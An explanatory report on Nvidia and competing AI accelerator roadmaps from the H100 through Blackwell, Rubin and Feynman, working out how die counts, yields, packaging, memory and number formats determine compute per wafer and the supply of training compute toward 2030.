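# AI accelerator roadmaps from Blackwell to Rubin and the supply of training compute in 2030

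## How wafers become training compute

AI accelerators are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. Its H100 was the standard chip in 2023 and 2024, its Blackwell generation took over during 2025, and Rubin comes next. AMD, Google and Amazon design competing chips. Chip designers announce schedules, called roadmaps, that state how fast each coming accelerator will be. Nvidia does this years in advance.

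Accelerator roadmaps help in estimating how much training compute will be available in 2030, but the number of chips is a poor unit for those estimates because accelerators differ in speed and in how much silicon, packaging and memory they use. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66 percent of the computing capacity. The supply of silicon, packaging and memory grows only as fast as manufacturers can build and equip factories, and a new design adds to training compute only to the extent that it does more arithmetic with the same inputs.

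### From wafer to die

Nearly every leading accelerator begins at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The starting material is a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes a cycle that the factory repeats. Machines deposit a layer of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned plate called a photomask, and etch away whatever the developed coating leaves exposed. Over hundreds of steps, this builds up the transistors and then the metal wiring between them.

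A die is one piece of silicon cut from the finished wafer. The largest die a lithography machine can print, known as the reticle limit, is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². A designer who wants more silicon than that in one accelerator has to join several dies. The other way to get more circuitry is to use smaller transistors, which TSMC offers in successive manufacturing processes with labels such as 5 nm and 3 nm.

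The yield, or share of dies that pass testing, is 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes, according to the methodology of Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset. Larger dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect.

### From die to package

The logic die does the arithmetic, but it is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. Each accelerator therefore carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins these stacks to the logic with a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), CoWoS places the logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with short, dense wiring that conventional packaging cannot match.

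The result is a package, which customers buy as one accelerator. The H100 package holds one logic die and five stacks of HBM, and its successor, the H200, holds the same logic die and six stacks of newer HBM, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. A Blackwell package has two logic dies.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Blackwell shipments through October 2025 at 6 million GPUs (graphics processing units, the older name for these accelerators). Epoch AI noticed from the small print on his slide that he was counting dies. At two dies per package, Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages, so comparing the 6 million figure with a count of H100s would double the number of new accelerators.

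Some chips are also lost in packaging, where a failure scraps both the logic die and the memory. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages survive the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat fewer survive the newer version that Blackwell needs. It also assumes about ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and a shipped accelerator, and installation takes more time. Wafers that TSMC finishes in the last weeks of 2030 will therefore not add to the compute available for training that year.

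### From package to training run

Data-center operators mount accelerators in servers and racks. Most Blackwell chips go into the NVL72, a rack that links 72 packages into one scale-up domain. Accelerators in the same scale-up domain have faster connections to one another than to those outside it. A large training run uses many such racks.

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Epoch AI, like most chip vendors, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. An accelerator's peak speed, in FLOP/s, is the speed it would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. In practice, they are idle while data arrives from memory, while other accelerators send results, and while operators restart failed machines. Model FLOP utilization (MFU), or utilization for short, is the number of operations per second that the training run needs,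 divided by the peak speed of its chips.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, according to a 2024 Epoch AI study of the limits to AI scaling. At a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s each on 16-bit numbers, those chips could have done about 10^26 operations in that time, so utilization was about 40 percent.

### The supply formula

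Multiplying along this chain gives the supply of training compute:

training compute = wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per package × peak FLOP/s per package × utilization × running time × share given to training

"Good dies" are those that pass testing and survive packaging. To illustrate the formula with invented round numbers, suppose a factory makes 10,000 wafers with 50 good dies on each, and every package needs one die. That makes 500,000 accelerators. If each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, and half of them are reserved for training, they supply about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, enough for a little over twenty runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

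Suppose the designer then releases an accelerator that is twice as fast, with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per package, because it contains two of the same dies. The 10,000 wafers still yield 500,000 dies, but these now fill only 250,000 packages, so the total is still 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If each die keeps its own memory and draws as much electricity as before, each package also needs twice as much memory and electricity.

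The new accelerator may still be a better product, because two dies can exchange data faster in one package than in separate ones. If that raises utilization, the supply of training compute also rises a little. But doubling the peak FLOP/s per accelerator in this way does not itself increase supply. For supply to double, the same area of silicon has to perform twice as many operations per second, through denser transistors, better circuit design or shorter number formats. The relevant measure is compute per wafer, the peak FLOP/s of all the accelerators that one processed wafer yields. In the example, it is 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s both before and after the change.

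Some forecasters track the area of silicon produced separately from its performance. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about near-term AI, has one line for the total area of AI chips produced, measured in H100-sized units, and another for their processing performance. In the last column, 25 million H100-sized units of silicon have the performance of 60 million H100s, so each unit of area does 2.4 times the work of an H100. Sales figures seldom allow this separation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled. The average TPU was therefore about a fifth faster (2 ÷ 1.65), but the shipment figures alone don't show how much of that gain came from extra silicon.

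A chip roadmap bears on only part of the formula:

| Factor | Does a chip roadmap change it? |
|---|---|
| Wafers | No. Factory building determines the total, though a new chip can shift demand from one process to another. |
| Good dies per wafer | Yes, through die size and through the yield of the chosen process. |
| Dies per package | Yes. |
| Peak FLOP/s per package | Yes. This is usually the headline figure. |
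| Utilization | In part. Memory speed and links between chips matter, and so do software and the model itself. |
| Running time | No. AI developers choose it. |
| Share given to training | No. It depends on how much capacity goes to serving customers and other work. |

Factors outside the chip designers' control can greatly change how much compute a single training run gets. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI considered running times of two to nine months and assumed that one laboratory would hold between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-center GPUs, with about 80 percent of those available for training. The range for running time spans a factor of 4.5 and the range for the laboratory's share a factor of 4, or 18 combined. Speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace designers need roughly six years to deliver an 18-fold gain. The uncertainty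 is smaller for the world's supply over a whole year, because the running time is fixed and there is no need to estimate one laboratory's share. The split between training and other uses remains uncertain, and Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is held outside the leading laboratories.

### When wafers are not the limit

The formula starts from wafers, but more wafers mean more working accelerators only while packaging, memory and electricity are sufficient. The number of working accelerators is the smallest of four numbers: how many the logic wafers allow, how many the packaging lines can assemble, how many memory makers can supply memory for, and how many the available electricity can run.

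Logic wafers were probably not the bottleneck for AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Its dataset methodology gives slightly lower figures of 87 percent for CoWoS and 10 percent for logic. Most of the remaining logic wafers go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. AI chip designers could outbid the makers of those products for wafers, but had no comparable customers to outbid for packaging.

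The bottleneck also shifts over time. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put the four designers' share of CoWoS output at 98 to 99 percent around the start of 2025. Their share then fell to about 85 percent as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, just as memory became scarce. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and logic supply to tighten as well, since Rubin moves to the 3 nm process.

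Nvidia's B300, the later Blackwell model, carries 288 GB of HBM, against 80 GB on the H100. If gigabytes of memory are the limit on production, each B300 takes the place of 3.6 H100s and must be 3.6 times as fast to keep total peak compute the same. The extra memory is also useful in itself, especially for serving models, so Nvidia may have good reason to add it anyway. If packaging is the limit, the same reasoning applies to interposer area, because fewer large packages fit on each CoWoS wafer.

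Electricity limits how many accelerators can run, rather than how many TSMC can make. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page puts the draw of a whole data center at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The 2024 scaling study projected that power would become the binding limit before chip manufacturing did. If power is the limit, total compute depends on compute per watt, so a chip that does twice the work on twice the power leaves the total unchanged.

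### Peak speed and the H100-equivalent

Vendors print the formula's "peak FLOP/s per package" on data sheets, but each accelerator has several peaks because it can work with numbers stored in more or fewer bits. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* page explains that longer formats are more precise but need more storage and computation. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (usually BF16) and about 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers (FP8). Nvidia's newest chips add a 4-bit format, NVFP4, in which groups of numbers share scale factors.

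Vendors also quote dense and sparse peaks. The dense peak applies to ordinary data, while the higher sparse peak applies only to data in which some values are zero or can be skipped. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure exaggerates the first chip's relative performance, so dense figures are safer to compare.

Analysts add up different accelerators by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the format is widely used for both training and running models. It calls the measure an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications.

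The choice of number format matters when chips speed up by different ratios as their numbers get shorter. The ratios are often roughly the same, but the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, appears to be an exception. Epoch AI rates it at 0.26 H100-equivalents, based on a reported speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Other reports give it a speed of 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Compared with the H100's 16-bit speed, that makes it about 0.35 H100-equivalents, a third more than Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI considers the public evidence on this chip uncertain, so part of the gap may be due to bad data.

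A new, shorter number format can create a much wider gap. Suppose an accelerator is twice as fast as the H100 at both 16 and 8 bits, and its 4-bit mode is twice as fast as its 8-bit mode. It is worth two H100s if 8-bit peaks are compared, but four if its 4-bit peak is divided by the H100's 8-bit peak. One remedy is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits, which gives the total processing performance measure that AI 2027's forecast uses. The accelerator then counts as two H100s even in its 4-bit mode.

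Utilization also has to match the number format used to count chips. The Llama 3.1 405B training run reached 40 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is only about 20 percent of its 8-bit peak. A forecaster who counts chips in 8-bit H100-equivalents and applies 40 percent utilization assumes that training will move to 8-bit arithmetic without losing efficiency.

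## What Nvidia's roadmap promises for each chip

The supply formula needs a peak speed for each accelerator. Nvidia publishes one for every number format, but the figures are hard to compare because Nvidia has changed its conventions from one product to the next. In BF16, the Rubin rack is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 NVL72, the first Blackwell version of the 72-accelerator rack, but its listed speed is lower. Nvidia lists a sparse speed of 360 PFLOP/s for the GB200 NVL72 and a dense speed of 288 PFLOP/s for the Rubin rack that replaces it, which also holds 72 accelerators. The GB200 NVL72's dense speed is 180 PFLOP/s.

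### Specifications from the H100 to Rubin

Some of Nvidia's published speeds need converting before the chips can be compared. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8, but notes in its data sheet that both speeds halve without sparsity. For the GB200, Nvidia gives figures for a "superchip" that carries two accelerators. Its BF16 and FP8 figures must therefore be halved twice, once for the two accelerators and once for sparsity. The results agree with the dense speeds per accelerator published by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Rubin's figures are already dense, so they need no conversion.

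| Per package | H100 | B200 (in GB200) | B300 (in GB300) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TSMC process | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| BF16, dense (PFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| FP8, dense (PFLOP/s) | 1.98 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| FP4, dense (PFLOP/s) | none | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 186 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |

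The H100's die, process and transistor entries come from an Nvidia comparison reproduced by Wccftech, a hardware news site. It describes 4NP as a version of TSMC's 5 nm process optimized for Nvidia. Nvidia gives Rubin's transistor count, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) gives its process.

Nvidia also sells the B200 in ordinary eight-accelerator servers, for which its figures work out at 9 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 per accelerator, 10 percent less than in the GB200. The B300's dense FP4 speed is also 10 percent lower in such servers. The B300's nominal memory capacity is 288 GB, of which 278 GB is usable according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Rubin's speeds are the least settled. Nvidia describes all values in its specifications for eight-accelerator Rubin servers as preliminary and "up to and subject to change".

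### Gains by number format

Dividing one column by another shows where each generation's gain lies.

| | H100 to GB200 | GB200 to B300 | GB200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2.6× | 1× | 1.6× |
| BF16, dense | 2.5× | 1× | 1.6× |
| FP8, dense | 2.5× | 1× | 3.5× |
| FP4, dense | no H100 figure | 1.5× | 3.5× |
| Memory capacity | 2.3× | 1.5× | 1.5× |

Die count, transistor count and speed grew roughly together from the H100 to the GB200. The GB200 has two dies instead of one, about 2.5 times the transistors, and about 2.5 times the speed in both number formats that the chips share.

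Like Blackwell, Rubin has two compute dies, each at about the reticle limit, but its 3 nm process fits 1.6 times as many transistors into the package. Speed rises by the same factor in BF16 and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia puts at 80 trillion operations a second for Blackwell and 130 trillion for Rubin. On 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use, Rubin is slower than Blackwell and about level with the H100. The 3.5-fold gain appears only in FP8 and the 4-bit and 6-bit formats.

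*Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report on the platform (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), breaks that gain into three factors. An Nvidia chip contains many copies of a processing block called a streaming multiprocessor, each with tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. Rubin has 224 of these blocks to Blackwell's 160, a factor of 1.4. Its clock runs at 2.38 GHz instead of 1.90 GHz, a factor of 1.25, and each block's tensor cores do twice as much work per clock cycle. The three factors multiply to 3.5.

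Nvidia doubled the tensor cores' work per cycle only for FP8 and shorter formats, so BF16 speed gains only from the first two factors, which together multiply it by 1.75. That would put Rubin at about 4.4 PFLOP/s in BF16, somewhat above the 4 that Nvidia lists. Nvidia may have rounded down, or may assume a lower clock speed for BF16 work. Either way, more than half of the short-format gain comes from the doubling. Chu and colleagues take the design as a sign that Nvidia expects most training and inference (the running of finished models) to move from BF16 to FP8 and FP4.

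Nvidia seems to make the same bet in its main claim about training, that Rubin racks can train a large model with a quarter as many accelerators as GB200 racks. Nvidia labels this a projection, for a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) in one month. Peak FP8 speed rises 3.5-fold, so a fourfold gain requires only slightly better utilization. With BF16 training, peak speed would rise only 1.6-fold, so utilization would have to rise 2.5-fold to reach the same gain.

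How Rubin compares with the long-run trend also depends on the format. Epoch AI puts the growth in speed per chip at about 1.6-fold a year, which compounds to 2.6-fold over the roughly two years Nvidia takes to release a new architecture. Rubin's gain is well below that in BF16 and well above it in FP8.

### What one Rubin is worth

One GB200 accelerator is worth 2.5 H100-equivalents in both BF16 and FP8. The B300 also has the same value in both formats. For Nvidia's chips up to this point, the choice between the two formats makes little difference to the conversion into H100s.

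For Rubin, the choice of number format greatly affects the conversion to H100-equivalents. One Rubin equals about 4 H100s in BF16 (4 ÷ 0.99) and about 9 in FP8 (17.5 ÷ 1.98, or 8.8). Nvidia is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a data center with 27,500 Rubin accelerators. That is equivalent to 111,000 H100s in BF16 and more than twice as many, 243,000, in FP8.

Using Rubin's 4-bit speed can raise the number further, to about 18 H100-equivalents. This divides Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s of FP4 by the H100's FP8 speed, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode. Weighting operations by their length in bits, as AI 2027 does, brings Rubin back to 8.8.

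Epoch AI's usual 8-bit count therefore includes Rubin's full gain. That is reasonable if developers train mostly in FP8 by the time they have Rubin. A developer who still trains in BF16 gets less than half the compute per chip that the 8-bit count implies.

### The 50 PFLOP/s figure

Nvidia's headline speed for Rubin, 50 PFLOP/s of "NVFP4 inference", is higher than any figure in the table. Nvidia lists 35 PFLOP/s for "NVFP4 training". A footnote marks the 50 as a sparse specification, but Nvidia compares it with a dense figure of 10 for Blackwell, which produces the often-repeated fivefold gain in inference speed. The gain is 3.5-fold if both figures are dense (35 against 10) and 2.5-fold if both are sparse (50 against 20).

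Nvidia also mixed sparse and dense figures when comparing whole racks. Lockwood, who keeps a website of notes on such hardware, records Nvidia's claim at GTC 2025, its annual conference, that the Rubin rack would have 3.3 times the performance of the GB300 rack. Dividing Rubin's 3,600 PFLOP/s, which Nvidia now labels sparse, by the 1,080 dense PFLOP/s it lists for the GB300 gives 3.3. With dense figures for both racks, the ratio is 2.3.

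Reaching 50 PFLOP/s in practice depends on a new kind of sparsity. Since the generation before the H100, Nvidia's chips have supported a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two numbers in every group of four must be zero. The chip doubles its speed by skipping the zeros. To use this pattern, developers had to set half of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero and then retrain the model. According to a later SemiAnalysis report, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), no developers did this.

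Rubin applies sparsity to activations instead, the intermediate values that a model computes as it runs, so no retraining is necessary. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues understood the feature as a circuit that finds zeros already in the data and leaves every other value unchanged. If so, the feature doesn't reduce accuracy, and the chip gets closer to 50 petaflops the more zeros the data contains. They expected developers to use it more than the old kind of sparsity because it works automatically. But they also reported that many engineers were skeptical, and thought it "very possible" that the 50 petaflops was purely a marketing figure, like Nvidia's earlier sparse speeds.

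In July, Nvidia described a use of the 2:4 pattern that looks less harmless. The chip applies it in attention, the step in which a language model scores how much each piece of text matters to every other piece, and compresses those scores before continuing the calculation. Nvidia calls this method "simple, safe, and effective". Ibarra and colleagues object that it throws away half of the attention scores, that this is "not obviously free", and that Nvidia has released no accuracy data. They add that the cloud company CoreWeave doesn't appear to have used the feature in its early Rubin benchmarks.

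The dispute matters little for training, because Nvidia itself quotes 35 PFLOP/s for that purpose and has published nothing linking the new sparsity to training. A forecast of training compute that starts from 50 PFLOP/s overstates Rubin's 4-bit training peak by 43 percent, even before accounting for utilization.

### The B300's extra 4-bit speed

Nvidia advertises the B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, as having 1.5 times the dense FP4 speed of the original Blackwell. That is accurate, and Nvidia also doubled the speed of the exponential calculations used in attention. But the figure can be a little misleading, because BF16 and FP8 speeds are unchanged, as is the sparse FP4 speed of 20 PFLOP/s.

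According to Nvidia, the B300 has two dies on the 4NP process with 208 billion transistors in total, the same as its predecessor, so the extra speed doesn't come from extra silicon either. Nvidia did make the chip much slower at other kinds of arithmetic. Speed on 64-bit numbers fell from 40 trillion operations a second per accelerator to about 1.4 trillion, and speed on 8-bit integers fell about thirtyfold. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia used some of that circuitry for 4-bit arithmetic, though its specifications don't confirm this.

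The B300 therefore counts for no more than the GB200 in H100-equivalents based on BF16 or FP8 speed, but for 50 percent more in those based on dense FP4 speed. The claim that Rubin is "3.5 times Blackwell" in FP4 holds only against the original Blackwell. Rubin is 2.3 times as fast in dense FP4 as the B300, its direct predecessor.

### When Nvidia counted dies as GPUs

At GTC 2025 Nvidia also changed how it counts GPUs. The number in a rack's name had been the number of packages, but Nvidia said that from Rubin onward it would be the number of large compute dies. The upcoming Rubin rack, with 72 packages of two dies each, was therefore named the "Vera Rubin NVL144" (Vera is the accompanying general-purpose processor). Lockwood notes that it had the same number of packages as the GB200 NVL72.

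Nvidia then returned to the name "NVL72", in late December 2025 according to Chu and colleagues, shortly before it presented Rubin in detail at the CES trade show. It had used the die count in the name for less than a year, but articles and forecasts from that period still use it. Dividing the rack's 3,600 PFLOP/s by the 144 in its old name gives 25 PFLOP/s per "GPU", half the figure for a package. Multiplying the speed of one package by 144 gives twice the rack's speed.

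Nvidia has also reused old names with new meanings. In its 2026 plan, "NVL144" is a rack that holds 144 packages of Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra. Each package has four dies, so the rack contains 576 compute dies, whereas the NVL144 in the 2025 plan contained 144. In the 2025 plan, Nvidia called the Rubin Ultra rack "NVL576". Descriptions of the 2028 systems now use 576 for the number of packages.

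### The plan for 2027 and 2028

Jensen Huang said at GTC 2025 that Rubin Ultra would arrive in the second half of 2027, a year after Rubin. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that each package would have four reticle-sized dies, 100 PFLOP/s in FP4 and 1 TB of HBM4e, a later version of the memory in Rubin. A new rack called Kyber would deliver 15,000 PFLOP/s of FP4 inference and 5,000 of FP8 training, and draw about 600 kW. Huang said he was announcing it so early because data-center builders have to plan land and power two to three years ahead.

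By these figures, Rubin Ultra has twice as many dies as Rubin and twice the headline FP4 speed. Its FP8 speed is also double, at about 35 PFLOP/s per package (the rack's speed divided by its 144 packages) against Rubin's 17.5. One Rubin Ultra would be worth about 18 H100-equivalents in FP8, but each die would be no faster than a Rubin die, so the faster package leaves the total in the supply formula unchanged.

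Rubin Ultra's 100 PFLOP/s is an inference figure, so it should be compared with Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s rather than its 35. If the ratio between the two Rubin figures holds, Rubin Ultra's dense FP4 speed would be about 70 PFLOP/s. Nvidia's claim that the Kyber rack improves on the GB300 rack 14-fold follows the same pattern as its 3.3-fold claim for Rubin, since it equals 15,000 PFLOP/s divided by the GB300 rack's dense 1,080. The Kyber rack also has twice as many packages and four times as many dies as the GB300 rack.

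For Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, the 2025 announcement gave a name and a year, 2028.

A year later, at GTC 2026, Nvidia kept both dates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) again lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 with four compute dies and 1 TB of memory, in the Kyber rack, which Nvidia had by then renamed NVL144. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) repeats the 100 PFLOP/s figure and describes the chip as Rubin with twice as many dies. The slide no longer included Rubin CPX, an inference accelerator.

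| As announced | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 2028 |
| Compute dies | 2 | 4 | Stacked, number not given |
| FP4 inference (PFLOP/s) | 50 | 100 | Not given |
| FP8 training (PFLOP/s) | 17.5 | About 35, from the rack figure | Not given |
| Memory | 288 GB HBM4 | 1 TB HBM4E | Custom HBM, capacity not given |
| Packages per rack | 72 | 144 | 144 in Kyber |

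Nvidia announced some of Feynman's features in 2026 but no performance figures. Huang said little more about the accelerator itself than that it would be a new GPU. Nvidia said Feynman would use stacked dies and custom HBM, and come with a new CPU called Rosa. Optical links between racks would allow scale-up domains of up to 1,152 packages.

Ibarra and colleagues infer from software Nvidia has released that Feynman is a completely new design, whereas they regard Rubin as a modest revision of Blackwell. The Next Platform expects Feynman to use a 2 nm process or smaller, made with lithography machines that can print only half the present maximum die area, and therefore to have at least eight dies per package. Eight dies of 429 mm² would have the same total area as Rubin Ultra's four of 858 mm², so the higher die count would not by itself mean more silicon. The stacked layers could add some,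 but Nvidia has not said what they will do. The Next Platform suggests they might hold only fast cache memory, which would free space for arithmetic circuits on the dies below, or might do arithmetic themselves.

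## Compute per wafer and per unit of packaging

How much a faster accelerator adds to the supply of training compute depends on its speed per unit of silicon, packaging and memory.

### How two dies work as one chip

*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gives the area of the H100's die as 814 mm², which is close to the reticle limit of 858 mm², so Nvidia could enlarge it by about 5 percent at most. Blackwell uses a process from the same 5 nm family as the H100, so smaller transistors did not help much either. To fit much more circuitry into a package, Nvidia had to add a second die.

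A calculation on one die often needs data from memory attached to the other, so Nvidia connects the dies with a link called NV-HBI. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis*, by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, gives the link's speed as 10 TB/s. The eight memory stacks in a Blackwell package supply about 8 TB/s in total, or about 4 TB/s from the four attached to each die. Even if the 10 TB/s counts traffic in both directions, each die can receive 5 TB/s from the other, which is enough to use the other die's memory at full speed. This helps the two dies work as a single processor.

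Such a fast link needs very short, dense wiring. In the H100, the interposer that carries this wiring is a single sheet of silicon. TSMC can make interposers larger than the reticle limit by printing several adjoining rectangles and connecting the wiring across the seams. But the sheet is only 0.1 mm thick, and Patel and colleagues warn that larger sheets can crack. SemiAnalysis also reports that large silicon interposers are hard to handle, which lowers yields.

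For Blackwell, Nvidia switched to CoWoS-L, a version of the process in which the interposer is mostly organic material, with small silicon bridges embedded where the wiring has to be densest. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes the B200 as Nvidia's first product with this kind of bridge. Rubin has the same basic arrangement.

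### Dies per wafer

A standard approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 858 mm² die, the terms are about 82 and 23, which leaves about 60 dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also assumes that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which reduces the result to 57.

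The areas of the newer dies are slightly uncertain. Epoch AI uses about 800 mm² for each B200 die in its estimate of the chip's manufacturing cost. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* also gives about 800 mm² for each Rubin die, while Nvidia says only that the dies are "reticle limited". For areas between 800 and 858 mm², the formula gives 60 to 65 dies per wafer, so 60 is a reasonable round number for all these chips.

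### Compute per wafer

Before any losses, one wafer therefore supplies 60 H100 packages, or 30 packages of a two-die accelerator. Multiplying these counts by each package's dense peak speed gives compute per wafer.

| Per logic wafer, before yield loss | H100 | B200 (in GB200) | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| BF16 (PFLOP/s) | 59 | 75 | 75 | 120 |
| FP8 (PFLOP/s) | 119 | 150 | 150 | 525 |
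| FP4 (PFLOP/s) | none | 300 | 450 | 1,050 |

From the H100 to the B200, speed per package rose 2.5-fold, but compute per wafer rose only about 1.25-fold in both BF16 and FP8. The rest of the gain comes from putting a second die in each package. Each Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, 30 percent more than the H100's 80 billion, and is about 26 percent faster. The exact gain per wafer depends on die area. With H100 dies at 814 mm², it is 1.2-fold if Blackwell's dies fill the 858 mm² reticle limit and 1.3-fold if they are 800 mm².

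Each Rubin package has the same number of dies as a Blackwell package, so compute per wafer rises by the same factors as compute per package, 1.6-fold in BF16 and 3.5-fold in FP8. The per-wafer gains would be about 8 percent smaller if Rubin's dies fill the reticle and Blackwell's are only 800 mm². Over the two generations from the H100 to Rubin, compute per wafer doubles in BF16 and rises 4.4-fold in FP8, while compute per package rises 4-fold in BF16 and 8.8-fold in FP8.

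The move to 3 nm gave Rubin 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, but later processes offer smaller gains. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will fit 20 percent more transistors into the same area than its 2 nm process, and that A13, due a year later, will add only 6 percent.

A 3 nm wafer also costs more than a 5 nm one, with median estimates from Epoch AI of $20,000 and $17,500 respectively. Per dollar spent on wafers, Rubin therefore provides about 1.4 times as much BF16 compute as Blackwell and 3.1 times as much FP8 compute.

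### Defects and yield

A die's yield depends on its area and on the defect density of the process. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reports that TSMC's 7 nm process had reached 0.09 defects per square centimeter three quarters after volume production began, and that the 5 nm process had a lower defect density than the 7 nm process at the same stage of development.

If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any defect is:

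yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. At a defect density of 0.09, a reticle-size die has 0.77 defects on average, and 46 percent of such dies have none. For dies of 1 square centimeter, 91 percent have none. Real defects tend to cluster, so somewhat more dies have no defects than this formula predicts.

By the same formula, only 21 percent of dies twice the size (1,716 mm²) would be free of defects, so a single die that large would be unattractive even if a machine could print it. With two separate dies, TSMC can test each one and package only those that work.

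Designers can also save a faulty die by switching off the damaged part. Nvidia's Vera CPU has 91 cores on its die, but Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia sells it with 88, so a die with up to three bad cores can still be used. The same method suits accelerators because they consist largely of identical blocks.

In an invented example, identical blocks cover three quarters of a reticle-size die, and the designer can switch off one of them. The die then works if no defect lands in the other quarter and at most one lands among the blocks. At the same defect density, the yield rises from 46 to 73 percent. This leaves some silicon unused, but Nvidia's published speeds count only the working blocks, so the compute-per-wafer figures already allow for it.

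Epoch AI models a yield of 40 to 70 percent for the B200's dies, with 60 percent most likely. At 60 percent, a wafer has 36 good dies, enough for 18 packages. Epoch AI's B200 cost estimate assumes that 65 to 95 percent of these packages survive CoWoS-L, compared with 95 to 99 percent for the older process used for the H100.

These losses can cancel Blackwell's whole gain per wafer. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, a wafer supplies about 14 B200s, or 36 PFLOP/s in BF16, compared with about 35 PFLOP/s for an H100 wafer with the same die yield and a 97 percent packaging yield. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, Blackwell would deliver less compute per wafer than the H100. That probably applied only to early production, if at all, since Epoch AI reports that a mask change had fixed Blackwell's packaging problem by late 2024 and that yields improved further in 2025. At a packaging yield of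 95 percent, Blackwell keeps nearly all of its 1.25-fold gain over the H100.

Rubin's gain is harder to cancel. With equal packaging yields, a Rubin wafer would supply less BF16 compute than a Blackwell wafer only if its share of good dies were below 38 percent, compared with Blackwell's 60 percent. For FP8, the threshold is 17 percent.

### Compute per CoWoS wafer

TSMC also does its CoWoS packaging on 300 mm wafers, so the number of packages per CoWoS wafer depends on the area of each interposer. Notebookcheck, a hardware news site, puts Blackwell at 3.3 times the reticle limit and Rubin at 4 times.

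Epoch AI estimates an interposer's area from the parts on top of it, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each memory stack. The H100 has one 814 mm² die, five working stacks and a blank piece of silicon in the sixth position for support, which add up to 1,540 mm². The same sum for the B200 gives about 2,570 mm², and its reported interposer is 10 percent larger than that. With the same margin, the H100's interposer would be about 1,700 mm², or two reticles.

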